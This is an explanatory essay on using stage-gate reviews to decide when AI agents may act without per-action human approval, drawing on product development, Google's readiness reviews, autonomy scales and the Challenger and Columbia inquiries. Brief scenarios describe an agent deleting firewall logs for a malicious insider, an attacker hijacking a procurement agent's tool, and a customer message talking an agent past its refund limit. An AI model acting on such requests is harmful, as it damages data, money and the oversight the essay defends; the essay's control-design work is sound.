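# Stage-gate reviews for AI agents: making logging, evaluation and oversight conditions of approval

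## Stage gates, AI agents and levels of autonomy

A stage gate is a review between two stages of a project, at which named people decide whether the project may proceed. Companies that develop new products have used such reviews since the 1980s, largely to stop weak projects before more money is spent on them. Organisations that deploy AI agents now face a similar decision. An agent, or agentic system, is an AI model connected to tools, data and permissions so that it can take several actions towards a goal. For example, it can look up an order, compare it with a policy, write to the customer and change the record. A cautious organisation begins by having a person check each action the agent proposes, and eventually someone asks whether that person is still necessary. A stage gate is a way for named people to answer that question at a planned time, using evidence.

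### Gates in product development

The method and its name come from Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University in Canada. In *Stage-Gate®*, Cooper (2026) recounts how he watched successful project teams take products from idea to launch and wrote down what they did as a kind of playbook. In the current version, a project begins with a search for ideas and then passes through five stages, with a gate before each: concept, business case, development, testing and validation, and launch. Cooper cites a 2010 benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used some form of the method, and a later global survey in which about 54% used it or something similar.

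At the gate, the project team presents deliverables that the organisation specified in advance, such as test results, a financial analysis and a plan for the next stage. The gatekeepers judge these against criteria and announce a decision. Cooper wants the gatekeepers to be senior managers from different functions who control the money and staff that the next stage needs. He insists that a gate is a decision about whether to commit resources, not a status meeting.

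Gatekeepers make one of four decisions, which Cooper calls Go, Kill, Hold and Recycle. Gatekeepers who "recycle" a project ask the team to repeat the previous stage and gather more information, according to the management-training publisher Mind Tools. A Go also sets the budget, headcount, timeline and date of the next gate, so that no project gets what Cooper calls "approval without resources". An agent project can fail this way if the gatekeepers let the agent act alone and assign nobody to read its logs.

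Cooper sorts the criteria by subject. Readiness criteria concern whether the project is mature enough for the next stage, and value criteria concern whether it is worth doing, which gatekeepers judge partly with a financial model and a scorecard. For agents, it is more useful to sort criteria by what happens when a project fails one. Failing a must-meet criterion blocks approval regardless of the other results. For example, a large saving in staff time cannot make up for the lack of an off-switch, because it does not make the agent easier to stop. With scored criteria, a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another, as when an attractive market compensates for a high unit cost. *Gates Types and Their Components*, a chapter in a handbook of product development, uses the term "rigid gate" for a review in which a project must pass every necessary criterion to continue.

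Cooper compares the sequence to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow as more cards come into view. With an agent, the company stakes authority more than money. A company that backs the wrong product mostly loses its own investment, but one that gives an agent too much authority may also lose its customers' money or data.

That difference bears on a recent change in Cooper's own thinking. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) complain that teams in many firms came to treat passing the gate as the goal, and rehearsed presentations instead of testing products. They add that only 30% of the projects firms approve for development succeed in the market. They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that gatekeepers ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed and, if they find none, issue a "Conditional Go" with quick tests to follow.

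The diagnosis probably holds for agents too (Cooper and Zhao note that versions of the method already exist for projects that adopt and deploy AI). The remedy is harder to transfer because it assumes that an organisation learns most efficiently by putting a system into use, and that mistakes serve as feedback on a prototype. But an organisation can learn a great deal from an agent that only makes recommendations, and can run it for months without giving it the power to change anything. Fast learning is a good reason to run the agent often at that stage, but a much weaker reason to remove the human approver early.

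### A precedent in software

Google has a review that is more relevant here, because it covers the machinery around a system more than the system's appeal. The company's site reliability engineers (SREs) keep its important services running. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes a "production readiness review", which a service has to go through before an SRE team will accept responsibility for it.

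One to three members of the SRE team review the service, usually with a checklist adapted to it. They check whether the service reports its errors to central logging systems, whether monitoring and alerts cover every failure that a user can see, and whether an update affects an unreasonably large part of the system at once. The reviewers and developers then agree on the order of repairs and make them together. After that, the reviewers train the rest of the SRE team, which gradually takes over the service. Logging and alerting must be in place before the handover, even if the service already works well for its users.

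The idea spread beyond Google. An article from USENIX, an association for computing-systems professionals, lists observability, incident handling, security and disaster recovery among the topics these reviews usually cover.

Each takeover typically occupied two or three SREs for two or three quarters, while other services waited in a queue. The review also came late, when the service was already live and its design was hard to change. Google first involved SREs earlier, then built shared frameworks that already included logging, metrics and traffic controls. With these frameworks, one engineer could usually bring in a service within a quarter. An organisation that expects to review dozens of agents might copy the shared frameworks first, since an agent built on shared logging and permission systems would already have much of the evidence its review needs. The chapter comes from the first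 edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten, so it shows how the practice developed but may not match what Google does today.

A production readiness review is only a partial precedent, because it moves responsibility from one group of people to another, while approving an agent at a gate moves a decision from a person to software.

### Capability, authority and access

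In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies describe an agentic system as a model, typically a large language model, combined with tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. An agent changes things in other systems, whereas a chatbot built on the same model produces text that a person may or may not use. The agencies write that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent "directly determine the level of risk".

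In one of their scenarios, a company has an agent that installs security patches, and to make the job easy it has given the agent write access across the file system. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both actions, so it carries them out.

Changing an agent's permissions or oversight can limit the damage it does, even if the model stays as competent and as easy to trick as before. If the agent can write only to the folders where patches go, the attempt to delete the logs fails. If the agent needs an administrator's consent for every deletion, a person has the chance to see a strange request before the logs disappear.

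An agent's capability is what it can do, its authority is what the organisation allows it to do, and its access is what its accounts and credentials let it reach. An organisation tests capability, grants authority by a decision, and sets access in the configuration of its systems. Different people usually do these things at different times, so mismatches arise. An agent that can negotiate a contract but has no authority to do so poses little risk. But an agent with authority only to read a customer's address may hold credentials that would let it delete the customer's account, in which case the credentials do not enforce the limit on its authority. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) holds that agent deployments fail most often where organisations confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of access they have granted it.

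*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a similar distinction. It uses "agency" for the capacity to carry out intentions, which depends heavily on an agent's tools, and "autonomy" for the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched has little agency and much autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has much agency and little autonomy. To show that autonomy is a design decision, the essay describes how developers could build a research agent at each of five levels of autonomy while keeping its model, tools and request the same. So when a team reports that its agent has become good enough to work alone, it is describing the agent's capability, and someone still has to decide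 how much authority to give it.

### Two scales of autonomy

Gartner's scale has four levels. They serve here as the names of the autonomy stages between which a gate can stand.

| Autonomy stage | What the agent may do | What people do | Controls that Gartner calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read defined data sources and show the output to the user who asked | Use the output as information | Scoped data access, user authentication, usage logging, basic functional and security tests |
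| Advise | Draft, recommend or propose, still with read-only access | Review every output and carry out actions by hand | The controls for "observe", plus tests for accuracy and invented facts, quality evaluations for the field of work, training on how far to rely on the agent |
| Act with approval | Write data, send messages, change configurations | Approve every action before it happens | Strong security testing, approval workflows with audit trails, incident response procedures made for agents |
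| Act autonomously | Carry out actions within set limits | Review exceptions, audit logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, circuit breakers that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold, a clear owner |

Gartner argues against governing all agents the same way. It says many companies either lock every agent down or trust every agent fully. In its view, heavy controls on a simple agent slow the work and tempt staff to build their own agents in secret, while light controls on an autonomous agent leave the company exposed. Gartner forecasts that many companies will have to pull such autonomous agents back. Its matching of controls to autonomy levels rests on professional judgement. The announcement includes no record of incidents showing that a given control belongs at one level rather than the one below, so a reviewer should treat the table as a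 sensible starting order and expect to move some controls between levels.

The Knight essay orders its five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant provides expertise and preferences when asked, while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

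These scales measure different things. The essay's levels measure how much the user takes part in the work. Gartner's lower two levels are defined by the agent having no write access, and its upper two by who consents to an action. Approval therefore appears at different levels. At Gartner's third level, a person approves every action, whereas the essay's approver, at the fourth of five levels, sees only selected ones. The essay treats an agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy. Gartner's autonomous agent, whose exceptions go to people for review, could have an approver or an observer in the essay's sense, depending on whether anyone can still steer it while it runs. A proposal to move an agent "to level 4" is ambiguous unless it names the scale.

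Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reliability engineers at Google, set out a further scale in *AI in SRE* for agents that deal with outages. It is based on which functions automation has taken over: monitoring, investigating, approving a remedy, carrying it out, and finally directing a whole sequence of remedies. Up to the second level, a human must approve any plan before the system acts on it. At the third, the agent acts without approval in specific, well-defined scenarios. They call the move between those two levels a critical step, and they want reviews to become more rigorous as the risk of unsupervised action grows. Gartner, which uses a different scale, likewise reserves its most rigorous governance for the level at which people no longer approve individual actions.

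A gate's conditions should depend on what an agent can reach and how easily anyone can undo its mistakes, as well as on its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that tags photographs in an internal archive and one that changes bank details in a payroll system may have the same level of autonomy, but they ought to face very different conditions. A wrong tag stays in place until someone corrects it, whereas a wrong bank detail sends a month's salary to a stranger.

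Even a single agent's level of autonomy can change. The Knight essay proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool that can manipulate a database, the certificate may lapse and the developer would have to apply again, though a minor update could get a quicker review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further and assess risk at the moment of action. For example, taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless on an ordinary afternoon but dangerous during a regional traffic peak.

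The essay is less clear about how to establish an agent's level. It suggests running the agent on a set of tasks with no human help and, if it falls below a chosen pass mark, adding help until it succeeds. The amount of help at that point would determine the level. This test is useful, but it finds the least help the agent needs to perform well, which again seems to measure capability. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's own view that a highly capable agent can operate at a low level by design. An organisation whose agent needed no help in the test would have good grounds to hold a gate review, and could still decide to keep the approver.

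### What a gate decides, and what has to replace the person

A stage gate authorises a whole class of actions, while per-action approval authorises one action by a running agent. The two are easy to confuse because both end with someone saying yes. Suppose a housing association uses an agent to book repairs. The agent proposes to send a plumber to flat 12 on Tuesday, and a dispatcher takes a few seconds to check and approve the proposal. This is per-action approval. Some months later, the head of repairs, the security lead and the finance manager hold a stage gate to decide whether the agent may book all routine plumbing visits without the dispatcher. A mistake at the gate can lead to wrong bookings until someone notices, whereas a mistake by the dispatcher affects only one visit. An earlier gate may well have introduced the dispatcher's approval, when the agent moved from advising to acting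 with approval.

Each step up Gartner's ladder removes something a person was doing. When an agent goes from observing to advising, people start from its draft instead of forming a judgement from scratch, and Gartner warns that such drafts can anchor them. At the next step, they no longer carry out the action by hand, so they can't notice halfway through that the account looks odd. At the last step, the agent no longer needs their approval for each action. An infrastructure prerequisite is the mechanism that replaces the lost check, and it must be working before the agent enters the new stage.

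The dispatcher who approves the agent's bookings does more than refuse bad ones. She also sets the pace, because the agent cannot book faster than she can read. She may notice that the tenth strange request of the morning resembles the other nine. She can stop all bookings by withholding approval, and if something goes wrong, everyone knows whom to ask. No single mechanism does all of this. A software rule can block known kinds of bad booking, a rate limit can restrain the pace, monitoring may detect the pattern, and a circuit breaker can stop the agent. Someone has to build each of these, and someone has to be responsible for the result. A team that asks only whether the agent books as accurately as the dispatcher will lose her other functions without noticing.

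The dispatcher's check may have been weaker than it looked. Gartner points out that approvals degrade under time pressure and fatigue, and the Knight essay lists rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of its approver level. If she approves everything without real review, the agent has been acting unsupervised for some time and the mechanisms were already overdue, even though a team could argue that little needs to replace her.

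Software applies a spending limit more reliably than a tired clerk, but it handles unforeseen cases much worse. Some actions should therefore stay with people even after a successful review.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies take a cautious version of this position. They recommend phased deployment, in which access and autonomy increase gradually and continuous evaluation determines when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. These recommendations are compatible if every phase stays within low-risk work. An agent could then gain more autonomy in sorting support tickets without taking on payroll work. The agencies ask designers to include mechanisms that prevent a system approved for low-risk work from moving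 into riskier work by itself. They describe their caution as provisional until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but do not specify how to judge that maturity.

In their conclusion, the agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and an appendix lists security measures to have in place before deploying any agent. As prerequisites, they must come first. If monitoring starts a month after the human approver is removed, no person or mechanism checks what the agent does during that month. The agencies leave each organisation to decide who judges whether monitoring is rigorous enough, on what evidence, and which result would count as a failure.

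## How vague criteria let missing infrastructure pass

Before an agent may act without approval for each action, its team might have to show that "adequate logging is in place". Requiring logs makes sense. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* that nobody can govern agents without data on what they do. He wants records of the tools and data an agent used, the identity or task it was acting for, and its reasons for choosing one step over another. Other people would accept much less and could still call their logs "adequate".

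Suppose the housing association whose agent books plumbing visits uses software that stores only the address, date and time of each visit. A tenant writes that water is coming through the ceiling, the agent books a plumber for nine days later, and the ceiling comes down. The association can see that the agent made the booking, but not whether the agent misread the message, looked up the wrong flat or found no earlier appointment. It also has no way to search for other tenants with the same problem. But because a log exists, nobody can prove a reviewer wrong for calling the logging adequate.

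Reviewers can pass this system in at least five ways.

| What happens | What someone says in the meeting | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The standard moves to fit what exists | "For plumbing visits, the booking record is adequate." | No description of adequate logging is older than the team's account of its own logs |
| A plan counts as the thing planned | "Logging is done. We signed the contract last week." | The evidence consists of designs, tickets and contracts, with no record from the running agent |
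| A good demonstration offsets the gap | "It got 196 out of 200 right, so I'm comfortable." | The reason for approval would be just as good if the agent kept no logs at all |
| The team may close the gap after launch | "We'll add it in the first month." | The due date falls after the launch, and the agent keeps its authority if the team misses it |
| An earlier lenient approval becomes the precedent | "We let the lettings agent through with the same logs." | The record cites a past decision where it should cite a test |

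If the reviewers postponed the logging, someone checking a year later will probably find the gap in the minutes. If they lowered the standard or accepted a plan, the entry will be "logging: met", the same as for an agent with excellent logs.

More precise wording makes it hard to lower the standard without anyone noticing, or to count a contract as a working log. But reviewers can still admit that an agent failed a precise criterion and approve it anyway, because the demonstration went well or because they approved a failing agent last time. To prevent that, the organisation needs a rule about what happens when an agent fails a criterion.

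### When the standard moves

If someone had asked the association's security lead before the project began what the log should contain, she might well have said the tenant's message and everything the agent looked up. By the time of the review, she knows that the log contains neither and that the association has already announced the launch. She now reasons that a plumbing visit is a small matter and that the booking record will do. She may be right, but she decided what "adequate" meant after learning what the log contained, and nobody, including her, can tell how much the launch date influenced her.

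The psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996) proposed an explanation for judgements like this in *Elastic Justification*. People think they should consider some factors, and they want to consider others that they know they shouldn't. The security lead should consider the quality of the logs, but she may also want to avoid the embarrassment of a delayed launch. Hsee hypothesised that an improper factor has more influence when the proper ones are ambiguous, or "elastic", and he found this effect in two studies in different contexts. His results also suggested that people may be justifying the judgement to themselves, in which case even a reviewer with no wish to mislead anyone could be swayed by an improper factor.

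The idea fits a review closely, because a vague criterion is open to interpretation and a deadline makes reviewers want to approve the agent. But the evidence is only two studies of individual judgement, and a gate has several reviewers who may want different things. A finance manager under pressure to cut costs may find thin logs adequate, while a security lead who dislikes the project may find good logs inadequate. So a vague criterion can lead reviewers to block a sound agent as well as pass a poor one. Passing a poor one is probably more common, since people who have spent a year on a project tend to press their case harder than anyone else in the review.

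For *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen ran three experiments in which people judged male and female applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs, such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants changed their view of the job to give more weight to whatever credentials a male applicant happened to have, but they did not credit him with better qualities than an identically described woman. In one experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

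This would be good news for anyone designing a gate, but later work has cast doubt on the original effect. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), point out that the early experiments had small samples. Their team, which included Uhlmann, combined materials from the first experiment and a 2007 follow-up in a study with much greater statistical power. They found no overall effect of an applicant's gender on the hiring criteria. Male participants slightly favoured women, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants showed almost no preference. The team had also asked 194 researchers to forecast the results, and 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

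The original finding may have been due to chance in small samples. Attitudes may also have changed in the 15 years between the studies, and participants who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women, perhaps to avoid appearing sexist. People who considered themselves highly objective did adjust their hiring criteria in favour of women. This is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup, but it gives reviewers little reason to trust their own feeling of objectivity.

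Tierney and colleagues did not rerun the commitment experiment, which tested the remedy and so matters most to a gate designer. Charles Ebersole's doctoral thesis, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), provides more recent evidence. In its last experiment, participants assessed studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. Before seeing any results, some had to say which of two research methods they considered more valid. Participants who had made no such commitment rejected the methods and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed to a method, prior beliefs did not predict how they judged the evidence.

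Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that beliefs drove this bias more than hopes did. Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to. They had every reason to welcome good news about day care, but they still judged the studies according to their belief. Actual parents were about as biased as people who only intended to have children, so having more at stake did not make them more careful. Advance commitment therefore looks useful against reviewers who already believe that an agent is ready, though there is less evidence here that it would help with reviewers who merely hope so.

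The participants in Ebersole's experiment made a specific commitment, choosing between two named methods before they saw any results. A company that commits a year in advance to "adequate logging" has committed to almost nothing, because it can decide at the review what the phrase means. The people who write a company's criteria also often know exactly what its agent records. If the housing association's engineers draft the logging condition after they have built the log, they will probably describe the log they built.

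### Plans and demonstrations

By the time of a review, planned logging can look finished because the team has an approved design, a budget and a signed contract with a software supplier. Nitesh Bansal runs R Systems, which develops AI systems for businesses. In TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*, he complains that companies treat AI as a matter of adopting tools and assume that buying the right one solves half their problems. The housing association could own an excellent logging product for months before anyone connects the agent to it. Even then, the product might record the agent's bookings but not its searches. A reviewer can check for both problems in a minute by asking the team to open yesterday's record for one booking.

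A demonstration is more persuasive than a plan because it is real evidence, but it only shows how well the agent performs. Suppose the association's agent has gone through 200 past requests and chosen a sensible visit for 196 of them. The reviewers now know roughly how often it makes mistakes on requests of that kind, but not how the association would find the other four or work out what caused them. If the agent handles 200 requests a week with the same error rate, it will make about four bad bookings a week, and the association will learn about them from its tenants.

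A more accurate agent makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier to trace. Reviewers may even take longer to notice that the log is missing, because months can pass before anyone needs it. Yet reviewers who add up scores for accuracy and logging let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

Whether a review catches missing infrastructure also depends on who is there to object. Michael Privat, chief data and engineering officer at Availity, which provides administrative services to healthcare firms, told TechTarget that most organisations he talks to treat ownership of agent governance as a problem for engineering, legal, compliance and production all at once. With so many owners, it may be nobody's job to point out that the log is missing, while the person giving the demonstration has every reason to argue for approval.

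### Precedent and postponement at NASA

A well-documented case of reviewers repeatedly accepting a known defect comes from NASA's space shuttle program. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, traced the problem back through years of earlier flights.

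NASA recovered the space shuttle's boosters after launches and inspected their joints. Engineers first found an eroded O-ring after the second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion, but that shuttle had returned safely, as did later ones with similar damage, and reviewers came to treat some erosion as acceptable.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described how officials justified this. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it about three times as deep, so officials based their standard on the damage they already had and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all, so it had no such margin and the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

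In July 1985, after damage to a backup ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible waived it for six flights in a row, and the commission found that the most senior shuttle managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been asked to prove that a launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Cooper and Zhao propose that gatekeepers should proceed unless they find a good reason not to, which would place a similar burden on whoever notices a missing log.

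In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA managers had largely followed the rules, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. At each review, engineers examined the O-ring damage, explained it and judged the risk acceptable, and that judgement became the starting point for the next review. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people in an organisation gradually come to see as normal something that would once have alarmed them. Her account is a problem for anyone who relies on gates, because NASA's formal reviews helped to create the precedent for accepting the damage.

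Much of this happened again with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had images. NASA used the term "in-family" for problems it had seen before, analysed and understood. It applied the term to foam strikes, although it had never properly understood them.

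The board also described how managers postponed a condition. In October 2002, foam hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers told the fuel tank project to find the cause, but they let the next shuttle fly before the answer was due, and then moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who wanted images of the wing had to show there was a problem before they could get the images that might have revealed one. The board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational failures behind the loss of Challenger.

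These cases show how acceptance can accumulate, but not how often it ends badly, because investigators study the organisations in which it did. NASA's managers used waivers and convenient categories to get around clear requirements and a formal launch constraint, so vague wording was not always to blame.

An agent's faults could show up much sooner than a shuttle's, because an agent may act 25 times in an hour, while Challenger's last flight was only the 25th of the shuttle programme. But NASA could inspect its O-rings, and without proper logs the housing association has nothing comparable to inspect. After a year without reported problems, it would not know whether its agent had made no serious mistakes or had made some that nobody could trace. The next team to ask for approval would probably cite that year as proof that the logs were good enough.

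### How many companies have the controls

Surveys suggest that many companies are adopting agents faster than they are building controls for them. TechTarget reports the Deloitte results below, and its second article reports the other three surveys.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | August and September 2025 | 3,235 respondents | 23% of companies used agents at least moderately, 74% planned to within two years, and 21% of respondents reported a mature governance model for agents |
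| McKinsey | 2025 edition of its *State of AI* survey | Nearly 2,000 respondents | 23% were scaling an agentic system somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting |
| McKinsey | 2026 edition of its *AI Trust Maturity Survey* | Nearly 500 organisations | About a third were taking steps to develop the necessary practices in strategy, governance and agent controls |
| R Systems with the research firm Everest Group | 2026 report | 206 organisations | 7% had policies specific to agents, and another 30% had only generic AI frameworks or none |

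Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice on governance, and R Systems sells AI systems, so all three stand to gain if the gap looks large. The findings are also hard to compare. TechTarget does not account for the remaining 63% of organisations in the R Systems survey. Deloitte's respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "mature", a problem much like deciding what counts as "adequate". A company whose agents only summarise documents may not need a separate policy for them.

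Even so, more than three times as many companies in Deloitte's survey planned substantial use of agents within two years as said their governance was already mature. Some will build the controls in time, but the others will reach their approval meetings with a launch date set and controls still missing.

These surveys cover policies, plans and self-assessments. None of the reported findings come from following an individual agent through a review and recording which conditions the reviewers relaxed. The claim that vague criteria let such gaps through is therefore an inference from the experiments with individuals and the history of the shuttle.

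Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they identify only after incidents in live use. Its announcement does not explain how the firm arrived at the number. If it means 40% of all enterprises, the figure seems high. Even if every company in Deloitte's survey carried out its plans, more than half of those with substantial agent use would have to demote or decommission one. Demoting an agent can also be a sensible response to new evidence. The late discovery of the gaps is more worrying, because a review could find many of them before anyone is harmed.

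### When room for judgement helps

Many engineers would object that nobody can write down in advance everything a good log needs. An experienced investigator might find that a log meets every written requirement but that the clocks on two systems differ by several minutes, so nobody can put the events in order. A detailed list can also narrow people's attention. If a criterion requires twelve fields, the team may supply them all and never check whether anyone can search them. On this view, a word like "adequate" is useful because it lets experts respond to what they find.

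The argument is strongest where experts agree on what "adequate" means and have learned from the results of their earlier judgements. An electrician who calls a house's wiring adequate is drawing on written codes, long training and many known faults. Reviewers of agents do not yet have much of this to draw on. Privat told TechTarget that teams are stretching older AI frameworks to cover agents, that policy is a generation behind, and that "everyone is improvising". Two capable reviewers can therefore mean different things by "adequate logging", and neither may have seen enough agents fail to know who is right.

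Loose criteria are also reasonable while an agent has little authority. If it only reads documents and shows a summary to the person who asked, reviewers can easily change their minds a week later, and they may learn what to ask for later. The same criteria are much riskier once the agent books visits without a dispatcher.

It also matters whether experts can use their judgement to stop a project or only to let it through. Before Challenger's launch, the Thiokol engineers could not prove that the cold would cause a failure, and Vaughan describes a technical culture in which concerns without numbers carried little weight. Managers had enough discretion to go ahead despite the engineers' warning. A review that let experts stop a launch for reasons they could not fully quantify would have served NASA better. So would a fixed rule against launching at temperatures below those of earlier flights,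 which is roughly what the engineers proposed.

An organisation can keep much of the benefit of expert judgement by letting reviewers add reasons to refuse approval, but not letting them excuse a missing log. A cautious or hostile reviewer could then hold up a sound agent indefinitely. The housing association could limit that risk by asking anyone who objects to describe a result that would satisfy them, so the team knows what to bring to the next review.

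## Writing prerequisites as criteria a system can fail

An agent can fail a criterion only if someone has described, before the test, what would count as failure. "Adequate logging" doesn't do this. A criterion that does is that an auditor can pick one of yesterday's refunds and find in the log which order record the agent read. The agent fails if the auditor can't find it.

Getting from the vague wording to the precise one takes four steps. The organisation decides exactly what it is approving, lists the checks that people make now and will stop making, names the mechanism that takes over each check, and writes a criterion for that mechanism. A list of controls copied from a published framework cannot replace these steps, because it will not include a check that only the company's own staff know they perform.

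Suppose a retailer's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, each for $50 or less. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a refund, and a clerk approves every refund before it is paid. The team now asks to let the agent pay these refunds without individual approval, which would move it from "act with approval" to "act autonomously" on Gartner's scale.

### Fixing the scope of approval

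"Let the agent pay small refunds" could describe many different systems, including next month's version running on another model, or the same agent connected to the retailer's shops abroad. The scope of approval is the exact agent version, task, tools, data, limits and environment that the reviewers accept, and anything outside it still needs a person.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, includes a form for recording this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. A company completes one profile for each use of an agent, so an agent used for both refunds and recruitment would need two. Three of the form's seven sections set boundaries by defining the agent's purpose, the workflow and data around it, and the actions it may take freely, only under certain conditions, or never. The other four cover technical controls,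 evidence for release, monitoring and changes, and signatures. For each action with serious consequences, the company also records whether anyone can reverse it and who must approve it.

Each section has a completion test, and the section on controls has two. The first, during design, requires a planned point of enforcement for every limit on the agent's authority. The second, before live operation, requires that the team has built those controls into the real system and that nobody can bypass them in normal use. A signed contract for a logging product might help meet the first test, but it would not be enough for the second.

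Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a similar boundary called the Agent Operating Envelope. It lists what the agent may and may not do, which accounts, data and tools it may use, how long the permission lasts, and what would end it. They have tried their method only on a fictional bank and acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it improves real decisions. The envelope is still a useful checklist of things that a short request leaves out.

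For the refund agent, the scope might look like this.

| Part of the scope | What the reviewers would approve | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | The version that went through testing, with its model, instructions and settings | Any later version, including one with an upgraded model from the supplier |
| Task | Paying refunds that the written policy allows | Goodwill payments, exchanges, disputed card charges |
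| Tools | Order lookup, the refund function of the payment service, messages to the customer | Changing an order, an address or a stored card |
| Data | The request, the order and that customer's refund history | Other customers' records |
| Limits | $50 per refund, 1,000 refunds a day | Several refunds on one order that together exceed $50 |
| Environment | The retailer's online shop in one country | Shops abroad, and requests that arrive through another company's agent |

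The limits deserve more thought than they usually get, because a cap on each refund doesn't cap the total. With a $50 cap, 1,000 refunds a day can still come to $50,000. A customer who bought eight items at $50 each could claim for each one separately and get $400 back without exceeding the cap. For this kind of reason, Cuneo and colleagues want the decision to cover simultaneous and sequential actions, as well as the total exposure.

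Other agents can also widen an agent's scope. If the retailer's chat assistant can call the refund agent, customers may reach the payment system by a route that nobody reviewed. The World Economic Forum's rule is that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. A chat assistant with no authority over refunds could then pass on a request but not cause a payment.

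The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and evaluates its permissions only when it first goes live. Other agents gradually start to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. With a written scope, a reviewer could at least have compared the agent's actual access with what the company had approved.

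Writing down the agent's scope sometimes settles the dispute over whether to approve it. Reviewers who would refuse to let it pay every kind of refund might let it pay refunds for parcels that the carrier has recorded as lost, because the carrier's record is enough to decide most of those cases. The team can then run the agent for those refunds, while clerks keep handling requests that depend on a customer's word.

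### Listing the checks that will disappear

Few clerks would describe approving a refund as several separate checks. To find out what they do, somebody has to sit with them for a day and ask. The refunds that they refused last month are probably the best source, because each refusal had a reason. If nothing in the new design would have stopped the same refund, the design has a hole in it. (If the clerks refused nothing, the agent may be excellent or the clerks may be clicking through, and the reviewers need to know which.)

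| What the clerk does now | What could take over | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the refund with the price paid | A rule in the payment service that rejects larger amounts | The agent can reach the payment service by a route the rule does not cover |
| Notices that a message contradicts the order | Tests on past requests, and a rule that sends doubtful ones to a clerk | The agent treats a doubtful case as a clear one |
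| Pays no faster than a person can read | A cap on refunds per hour and per day | The cap counts refunds but ignores their value |
| Recognises the fourth claim from one address in a week | Monitoring across customers and addresses | The system sends an alert when nobody is on duty |
| Stops paying when something looks wrong | A switch that blocks the agent's payments | The switch works only if the agent obeys it |
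| Puts a name to the decision | A log of each refund and a named owner for the agent | The log contains the payment but not the grounds for it |

The right-hand column is the raw material for the criteria, since each entry is a failure that a tester can try to cause.

An instruction to the agent does not count as a mechanism. If the team wrote "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, the agent would usually comply, but a cleverly worded message from a customer might persuade it to do something else. A rule in the payment service can't be bypassed this way because the service doesn't read customers' messages. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, enforcement of important prohibitions should not depend on how the agent interprets them. The World Economic Forum likewise says that the safety of a critical boundary should not depend only on one AI system checking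 another.

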